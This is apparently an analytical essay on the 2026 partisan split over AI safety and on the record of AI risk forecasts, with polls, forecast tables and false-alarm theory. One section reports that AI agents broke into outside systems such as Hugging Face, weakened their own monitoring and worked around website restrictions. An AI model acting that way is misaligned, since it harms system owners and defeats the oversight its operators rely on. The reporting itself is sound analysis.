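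- Governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was the easiest agreement to reach. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder, and a full pause hardest.

The early objections were nonpartisan, and a congressional committee could have usefully examined them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, did not want a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the necessary cooperation between governments was "highly unrealistic". Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the companies would control the audits themselves until they made their commitments firm and public.

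Fifty-one days before the midterm elections, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

On Monday 14 September Trump published six posts about AI. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the fear of AI as "even wilder" than the "RUSSIA HOAX" and the "Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He blamed Democrats for stoking the panic, called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president with a high IQ. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump translated a complicated debate into the "partisan grammar" of his movement, which treats the president's critics as part of a single long conspiracy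 against him.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His suggestion that regulation would ruin them contradicts Sacks, who thinks they want it because it would make them richer. A Republican legislator didn't need to decide which of them was right, because both views implied that he should ignore the warning.

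*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vance and Speaker Johnson backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act. The leaders of the two parties had taken opposite sides within a week of Coxon's resignation. Good access to Republicans had not prevented this split. ABC News reports that Altman had met Trump only the week before, at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas.

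Trump's actions were less dismissive than his posts. His government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and he boasted on the same day of having stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that American and Chinese officials were also planning talks in mid-September about AI risks.

### "The same people"

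A week later Trump used the climate comparison to question the credibility of the people warning about AI. He wrote in a post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reproduces, that "the same people" who had predicted global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now predicting that AI would. He repeated this at the United Nations the next day, 22 September.

An argument like this can lower trust in AI experts without giving any information about AI. Suppose a conservative voter thinks a technical warning has a 60% chance of being honest and competent if it comes from a stranger, but only a 20% chance if it comes from a climate scientist. If the argument persuades her that there is a 50% chance AI researchers belong to the same crowd as climate scientists, and she otherwise sees them as strangers, her estimate for their warnings falls from 60% to 0.5 × 60%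 + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. These percentages are invented, but the argument works on anyone who already distrusts climate scientists and knows little about AI researchers, including many Republican voters.

Trump's claim is mostly wrong on the facts. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report about the danger of passing 1.5°C of warming. That report did not predict that everyone would be dead. The people who raised the alarm about AI in September were a young engineer and the heads of AI companies. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has warned about both climate change and AI, and so has Musk, though he is an awkward example for Trump to use.

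The comparison with climate scientists is still hard for an AI expert to answer. If she distances herself from them, she seems to concede that they deserve distrust, and she will annoy Democrats. If she defends them, she confirms to Trump's supporters that she is on the other side. She should probably say nothing about climate and talk about what AI agents did to Hugging Face in July.

The comparison caught on quickly. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection published *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026) a day after the first posts. How much distrust the comparison transferred is unknown. In Zhang's experiment, trust in US scientists in general fell only about 15% to 25% as much as trust in *Nature*, and even that effect was weaker on reanalysis. Reminding people of the endorsement had no significant effect on whether they believed *Nature* about climate change.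 Distrust doesn't seem to spread very far on its own. But nobody told participants that the two groups were the same people, and a president who says so repeatedly could have a bigger effect.

### How divided voters are

In 2023, 42% of liberal Americans and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the liberal figure had risen to 61%, while the conservative figure was 44%. In a separate poll on 18 to 21 September 2026, just after Trump's posts, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

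Other pollsters find much more agreement between the parties. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that worries about AI "cross party lines".

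| Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Risks of AI are very serious, September 2026 | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, June 2025 | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |
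| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively, March 2025 | 36% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pew asked about daily life, which brings to mind chatbots, jobs and children's homework, and a person can dislike all of those without thinking AI threatens human survival. Pew also asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while YouGov's September question picked out those who found the risks *very* serious. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. A Republican who is somewhat worried counts towards the 73% but would not be counted in a figure that includes only the strongest answer. "Liberals" and "conservatives" are also narrower groups than the two parties, which include many moderates.

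Timing explains some of it too. Republicans used to be the more worried party in Pew's surveys. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were worried fell by 9 points while the share of Democrats rose by 5, so the tie in June 2025 came as Democrats were overtaking Republicans. YouGov found roughly the same shift, with liberals becoming more worried and conservatives not.

The polls don't show whether conservatives were following Trump. If they were, their fear of extinction might have fallen, but it stayed flat. However, a year of alarming news seems to have made liberals much more fearful, so perhaps Trump prevented a rise among conservatives.

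Support for rules is broader than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Republicans are roughly 30% of American adults, so even if the other 14% were all Republicans, more than half of the party would still favour the requirement. The same reasoning doesn't work for the 73% worried about human survival, because the other 27% could include most Republicans.

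Answers to Pew's question about regulation suggest that many partisans may object less to regulation when they like the regulator. Two months after Trump took office, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, and much less likely to trust the European Union (33% against 54%). This is mixed news for AI safety experts, because their request for safety standards is the least divisive part of their message, but their standing as experts depends on the most divisive part, the claim about extinction.

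### Ninety-nine to one

Republican politicians have defied the White House on AI when the issue was something other than extinction. In 2025 Trump's main budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium passed the House with so little notice that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she would have voted against the bill had she known it was there. According to Woolf, seventeen Republican governors then wrote to congressional leaders in protest, Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled, and a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years collapsed after Bannon and others lobbied against it. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to one.

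Far fewer Republicans really opposed the moratorium than voted against it, though there were enough to defeat the technology industry and the White House together. Mark Beall, who lobbies for AI safeguards, recalled that at about one in the morning everyone realised the moratorium didn't have the votes to pass, and senators who had wanted it, including Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, joined the winning side.

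Safety experts did not persuade most of the rebels to act. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator and former school counsellor in Texas, did not want Congress to undo a law protecting children. The governors were defending their states' powers. Some evangelicals object that building a mind greater than a human one usurps God's place, which Allen calls "blasphemous". These motives can win votes for the policies safety experts want, but they don't make the experts more credible. Support based on them may last longer than support based on trust in experts, because Trump can't dismiss a Republican like Paxton as a Democrat.

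Despite their opposing politics, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, spoke from the same stage in Washington on 15 September 2026, the day after the "hoax" posts. The Future of Life Institute organised the event. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie". Bannon, who followed him, said citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

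Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, and planned to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon wants to cut China off completely from American chips and technology. A single international policy is unlikely to satisfy both.

Their alliance gives conservatives someone they trust who disagrees with Trump, which can slow AI safety's turn into a partisan issue. But neither man leads his party, and Bannon holds no office. Both are hostile to technology billionaires, and that hostility may extend to an expert who used to work at Anthropic or whose salary comes from a billionaire's foundation.

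### Outside the United States

British politics shows that the American pattern isn't inevitable. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to stress crime, cyberattacks and weapons. The right had founded the institute and the left dropped "safety" from its name, the reverse of what American party politics would predict. Washington may have influenced the choice of word, though. Three days before the change, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". More importantly, the institute continued to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour under its new name.

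The summits have changed in the same way. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. American party politics doesn't fully explain this change, because France had chosen its title before Trump won the 2024 election. Many governments wanted investment and access to the technology, and discussions of catastrophe offered them little of either. The United States and Britain, whose governments had opposite political leanings, both refused to sign the Paris declaration.

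Trump tried to take the American argument abroad in his UN speech of 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that the technology was now called super intelligence, though Borenstein observed that the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Less than an hour before Trump spoke, Guterres had called for "responsible pacing", citing a new UN scientific report that found a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman went to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had rejected. That probably helped them with foreign governments but not with Republicans who dislike the UN.

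Americans often cite China when arguing against safety experts. Trump said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, and on the weekend of Amodei's essay, Sacks and others argued that rivals unconcerned about safety would catch up. Chinese officials were also worried about AI, at first mainly about its use by foreign enemies. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that other powers could use AI to threaten social order, and singled out American models for their hacking abilities.

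In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it harder to argue that American Democrats invented the fear of extinction. It does not commit Beijing to slowing down, though, and Chinese companies have kept releasing models.

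## The record of AI safety predictions

President Trump accused AI safety experts of raising false alarms when he said "the same people" had predicted both a climate apocalypse and an AI one. The charge would matter even if no politician had made it, because experts who keep warning of things that don't happen deserve less trust, whichever party they support. Anyone can check the charge by comparing the experts' original words with what followed.

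### Five kinds of warning

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen within the time and place the warning named. Many famous AI warnings can't be false alarms in this sense, because they named no time. Warnings fall into five groups:

- Some gave a deadline, and the event did not happen by then.
- Some gave a date that has not arrived. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagined AI surpassing humans at every task during 2027.
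- Some gave no date, such as the claim that AI could one day cause human extinction.
- Some led people to take precautions, after which the harm did not occur. Outside AI, the Y2K computer bug is the standard example.
- Some have come true.

Critics tend to count every warning that hasn't come true as a failure, and they also cite failed predictions from other fields. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) opens with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Russell was talking about nuclear war, so his mistake is weak evidence about the predictions of computer scientists 60 years later.

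Defenders of AI safety predictions tend to judge the record too generously. They usually count only missed deadlines as failures, but a warning without a date can't be proved wrong, so its author deserves no credit for avoiding that. They also tend to claim credit for any disaster that a precaution might have prevented, though it is often impossible to tell whether the precaution did any good.

The two sides also disagree about whose predictions to count. Critics often treat the whole field as one forecaster, so a chief executive's bad guess counts against a professor who never agreed with it. Defenders prefer to cite their best forecasters. The table lists eight of the warnings that come up most often.

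| Warning | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models like GPT-2 could be misused for fake news and spam (2019) | None | OpenAI found no misuse of the early versions |
| AI poses "profound risks", so laboratories should pause (2023) | None | Nobody paused |
| Future open models will help people obtain pandemic viruses (2023) | None | Unresolved |
| "Substantial risk" that AI could supply the missing steps in making bioweapons (2023) | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Deadline passed, evidence mixed |
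| AI deception could disrupt the 2024 elections | November 2024 | Mostly wrong |
| AI will write 90% of code (2025) | September 2025 | Wrong as stated |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (2025) | 2026 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI surpasses humans at everything (*AI 2027*) | 2027 as the likeliest year | Not yet due |

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that it feared malicious uses, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, but it set no date for any of these. It called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

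OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported before the full release that it had found no malicious uses of the versions already available, and that five other groups had copied the complete model. Those copies did no obvious damage, so holding back the original probably prevented little harm. OpenAI was too worried about this model, although people later used stronger ones for spam and forged articles.

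Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work hard to reproduce. Critics still cite GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI called "too dangerous to release", although that phrase does not appear in the announcement. The episode is especially useful to critics of Anthropic because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded the company.

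The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter raised the danger through questions such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and did not predict when such a loss might happen.

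No laboratory paused its work in response to the letter, as Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* pointed out. Within three months of the letter, Elon Musk, its best-known signatory, said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", Fortune (2023) reported.

In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, used the letter against Anthropic, which had just called for the option of a slowdown. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) said that three years had passed, "yet humans are still around", and that most "AI doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all jobs. But the letter did not predict that humans would be gone by 2026, and the retreat had not happened. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that mentioned possible extinction and called for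 a ban on superintelligence, and more than 134,000 people have signed it.

The letter is partly to blame. People who demand an emergency stop give the impression that they expect an emergency soon, even if they avoid naming a date. The request also looked like a gesture because a leading signatory did not expect it to succeed.

### Biological weapons

Some of the most alarming warnings concern open source models. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, described an event at which participants tried to get help obtaining the 1918 pandemic flu virus from two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed. The paper concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, but gave no date for when this would happen. The event had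 no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the models had helped.

In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate hearing that extrapolating to the systems expected in "two to three years" suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces of bioweapons production, Fox News reported. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

The best test of the claim began just before the window opened. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks,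 compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

This result should only partly reassure people about mid-2025 models. So few people in either group finished that the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that novices with AI beat expert scores on several computer-based biology tests, which require no manual skill.

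Yann LeCun and other supporters of open models have long argued that a chatbot gives a would-be terrorist little help beyond what a search engine provides. The trial supports that claim for 2025 models, but it can't show whether mid-2026 models met Amodei's description. The absence of an attack does not prove him wrong either, because he predicted a risk that AI would gain an ability.

### The 2024 elections

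Fears about AI's effect on elections could be checked once the elections were held. In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that AI's potential for manipulation and disinformation was among his greatest concerns, with a presidential election due the next year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

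Little other AI-generated election content made a visible difference. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive and that someone could have made the rest cheaply without AI. They argued that people had blamed AI for a much older political problem.

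In its common form, the warning about 2024 was a false alarm. US regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls soon after the New Hampshire incident, but a ban on one kind of call can't explain such a quiet year. AI safety experts were only some of the people who gave the warning. Politicians, journalists and disinformation specialists were at least as prominent, and few of them were thinking about human extinction.

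### Amodei's forecasts on code and jobs

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within 12. Six months later, most programmers outside AI companies were still writing much of their own code. Amodei said in October that the 90% figure was correct for Anthropic and some of its customers, but he had not limited the forecast to them.

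This is the clearest failure on the list, though Amodei was right about the direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A legislator who relied on Amodei's dates would have expected too much too soon, but would still have been closer to the truth by the end of 2026 than one who dismissed him altogether.

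Amodei's forecast about jobs is harder to judge. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. By August, David Sacks was calling such predictions "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). The Internet Governance Project cited an unemployment rate of 4.3% in June 2026 as evidence against the job warnings. That was one month after the earliest date Amodei had given and almost four years before the latest. Critics can fairly complain about such a wide time range, since nobody can declare the forecast wrong until 2030.

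Anthropic also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a forecast that can be checked within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability at only about 6%, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. Redwood is also an AI safety group, so if the forecast fails, at least some safety experts will have correctly doubted it.

### A scenario with a year in its title

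*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. Its systems can do most of a research engineer's job at the start of 2027 and surpass humans at every task by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one more hopeful than the other. The authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also warned that their forecast was much less certain after 2026, and that events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster.

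The year in the title of AI 2027 was the forecasters' mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The two can be far apart. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the other 65% thinly over the following decades would call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance to later years.

*AI 2027* put the distinction in a footnote, and many readers missed it. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described Daniel Kokotajlo at a whiteboard explaining that AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold", a condition that is easy to forget. *AI 2027* had no prominent explanation of the distinction until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. When the forecast dates later moved, the Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert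 had delayed AI's "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that such articles compared the old mode with a new median. The complaint is correct, but readers were likely to remember the year in the title.

The same post lists median forecasts from Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for when AI will match top human experts at virtually every mental task. The April 2026 figures include the shift of about 1.5 years that the group announced that month.

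| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on one test of programming ability by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly beat their prediction. They also admitted that an error in a graph published with the scenario made coding progress look faster than their own model implied. Forecasters who grade themselves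 may be tempted to be lenient, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published every prediction in a spreadsheet, so other people can redo the grading.

The dates started moving earlier again in April, mainly because programming agents had improved faster than the group expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still in August. In November, the model-testing nonprofit METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's main estimate, as reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

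METR guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the current speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than work without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

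Other people also changed their predicted dates. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *Quickly, There’s No Time* a new prediction by Paul Christiano, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute, that AI could take over within six to 12 months.

The new dates warrant caution, partly because METR removed some of its key evidence from the public version of its report. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured how fast AI is improving AI research, which does not show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon master everything else. Other fields may depend on data that researchers can't collect quickly.

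Good forecasters revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but a median that moves almost three years later and then back again is too unstable to justify planning a law around a particular year. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan went much further in 2025, claiming that events had already disproved the idea that AGI would arrive soon. Congress still seems willing to hear from Kokotajlo despite the revisions. According to the AI Futures Project, he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

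### Agents that evaded restrictions

Safety researchers had warned for years that an AI system pursuing a goal might treat rules and safeguards as obstacles. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed cases of this. OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, and some weakened their own monitoring. Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites when they should have stopped. An Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the Institute.

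These incidents are the best evidence in the experts' favour, partly because two of the three sources had commercial reasons not to disclose them. Real agents were breaking into systems months before January 2027, when the fictional safety team in *AI 2027* discovers that its model could hack into servers and evade detection, but doesn't know whether it would.

The incidents were still far from catastrophic. Most did little direct harm, and the Institute had switched off some safeguards for its test. OpenAI thought some of its agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks. Someone who never believed AI would cause extinction can accept all of these reports and conclude only that companies need better security. But it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the idea of agents evading human control as science fiction.

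### How little a quiet period proves

The fact that humans are still around is some evidence against high estimates of AI risk, and its strength can be calculated. Suppose an expert says AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a sceptic says 0.1%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the expert is right and 99.7% if the sceptic is right.

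Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.73, which measures how far the evidence should move someone who is undecided. A legislator who began with even odds that the expert is right should multiply them by 0.73, so three uneventful years should lower her estimate only slightly, from 50% to 42%.

A missed deadline can matter much more. The table compares several kinds of evidence for someone who starts at 50%.

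| What happened | Chance if the expert is right | Chance if the sceptic is right | Likelihood ratio | New belief in the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quiet years | 73% | 99.7% | 0.73 | 42% |
| Ten quiet years | 35% | 99% | 0.35 | 26% |
| Missed deadline that the expert was 90% sure of and the sceptic gave 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Missed deadline that the expert gave 30% and the sceptic gave 5% | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

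A failed forecast damages credibility about as much as 21 uneventful years if it was confident, and about as much as three if it was hedged. It therefore matters whether *AI 2027* called 2027 likely or only more likely than any other single year. For the same reason, Amodei's prediction about code, which he made with little hedging, should count against his judgement of dates more than anything in the pause letter counts against its signatories.

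The calculation probably overstates how much can be learned from years without a catastrophe, because it assumes a constant yearly risk and few experts think the risk has been constant. Most believe the danger begins when AI becomes capable enough to act on its own against human opposition. On that view, nobody should have expected the chatbots of 2023 to cause a catastrophe, and three years without one are almost no evidence either way. But experts can then keep saying "not yet" indefinitely unless they specify in advance an ability that would make AI dangerous.

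### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made predictions too, and the same test applies to them. Predicting that AI will never do something is riskier than predicting that it eventually will, because a single counterexample at any time would refute the first prediction.

In one of the best-known failed predictions, LeCun said in January 2022 that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering a question about this example. In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A's on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A about two months later.

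Even professional forecasters with no strong opinions on AI risk expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2021 a group of them predicted that the best model would score about 13% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50%. Lifland wrote at the time that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress.

Sacks has a more mixed record. In an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced with approval, he declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company's model had improved itself and pulled far ahead of its rivals. He was right about the competition, and the leading companies were still overtaking one another in late 2026. But *AI 2027*, the most prominent of those narratives, was only four months old and did not describe AI taking over its own development until 2027,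 so he judged that forecast wrong before its date. He also wrote that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. The agents of 2026 make that claim harder to defend, although he could reply that people had set their goals and the agents had only chosen the methods.

None of these mistakes shows that AI will cause a catastrophe. Being wrong about tables doesn't make LeCun wrong about extinction, just as being wrong about code wouldn't make Amodei wrong about bioweapons. But the sceptics' errors seem to have damaged their credibility with policymakers much less than safety experts' errors have, probably because sceptics who underestimate AI aren't asking anyone to pass a law.

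## What false alarms do to trust in warnings

Several AI warnings did not come true by their predicted dates. *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, offers the best-known theory of how false alarms affect listeners. According to the theory, people trust the next warning a little less each time a danger fails to arrive, until they stop protecting themselves even when the danger is real.

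False alarms do lead people to ignore warnings in some places. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation alarm has sounded falsely so often that residents have stopped leaving. The mayor still drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for them, but "nobody's coming up", he told the magazine Nautilus. Researchers studying hurricanes, floods and tornadoes have found the same effect only some of the time.

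### Why a good warner is usually wrong

A forecaster can miss an event or give a false alarm. Because she is rarely certain, she has to choose how much evidence justifies a warning. If she warns on weaker evidence, she will miss fewer events but give more false alarms. She can reduce both kinds of mistake only with better information.

After 2011, the US National Weather Service began to put more effort into reducing false tornado alarms. The trade-off was that forecasters missed more storms and average notice fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a well-known Alabama weatherman, thought it was worth it: "if we lose a little lead-time, I don't have any problem with that".

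False alarms are especially hard to avoid when the event is rare. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event happens. Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster warns about, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of uneventful occasions on which she warns anyway. Then:

share of warnings that prove right = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose an expert warns about a kind of event that happens on 1% of occasions. She warns of 90% of the events (her hit rate) and also warns on 10% of the occasions when nothing happens (her false alarm rate). Over 1,000 occasions, she will warn of nine of the ten events and give false warnings on 99 of the other 990 occasions. Nine of her 108 warnings, or about 8%, will prove right. Her false alarm *ratio*, the share of her warnings that prove false, is 92%, even though her false alarm *rate* is only 10%.

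| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Warnings that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |

The forecaster in the third row is more reluctant to warn. Her warnings are right almost three times as often as those of the forecaster in the second row, but she misses four events in ten instead of one. Even the much better informed forecaster in the fourth row gives more false alarms than correct warnings.

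It can still make sense to heed someone who is wrong 11 times out of 12. A listener who acts on all 108 warnings takes 12 precautions for every event that happens, so if the precautions work, they are worth taking whenever the event would do more than 12 times as much harm as one precaution. A catastrophe caused by AI would easily do that much harm. But if the possible loss is big enough, the same reasoning would justify heeding someone who warns at random, so a legislator also needs to know whether the expert has any skill at prediction.

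An expert's skill becomes clear from their record only slowly. Someone who warned at random about an event with a 1% base rate would be right 1% of the time. That person would have about a 90% chance of ten false alarms in a row, compared with 42% for the skilled forecaster. A listener who began with even odds that the forecaster was skilled should therefore still see a 32% chance of skill after ten false alarms.

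### Four studies of tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good test of Breznitz's theory because the Weather Service issues so many of them. Each one covers a specific area and period, and officials later record whether a tornado touched down. Most warnings are false alarms. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) puts the share at 76% in 2003 and questions the belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond.

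Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill more people in places that have had many false alarms, as we would expect if false alarms make people careless. Using data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they estimated that a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher led to between 12% and 29% more deaths, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of notice. False alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so the Weather Service could not have saved lives by accepting more of one to reduce the other. But they had no data on who took shelter, and something else about places with many false alarms might explain the deaths.

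*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. The errors included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so a forecaster can't necessarily protect her reputation by warning less often. These are correlations, however, and people who already distrust the Weather Service may remember more of its mistakes.

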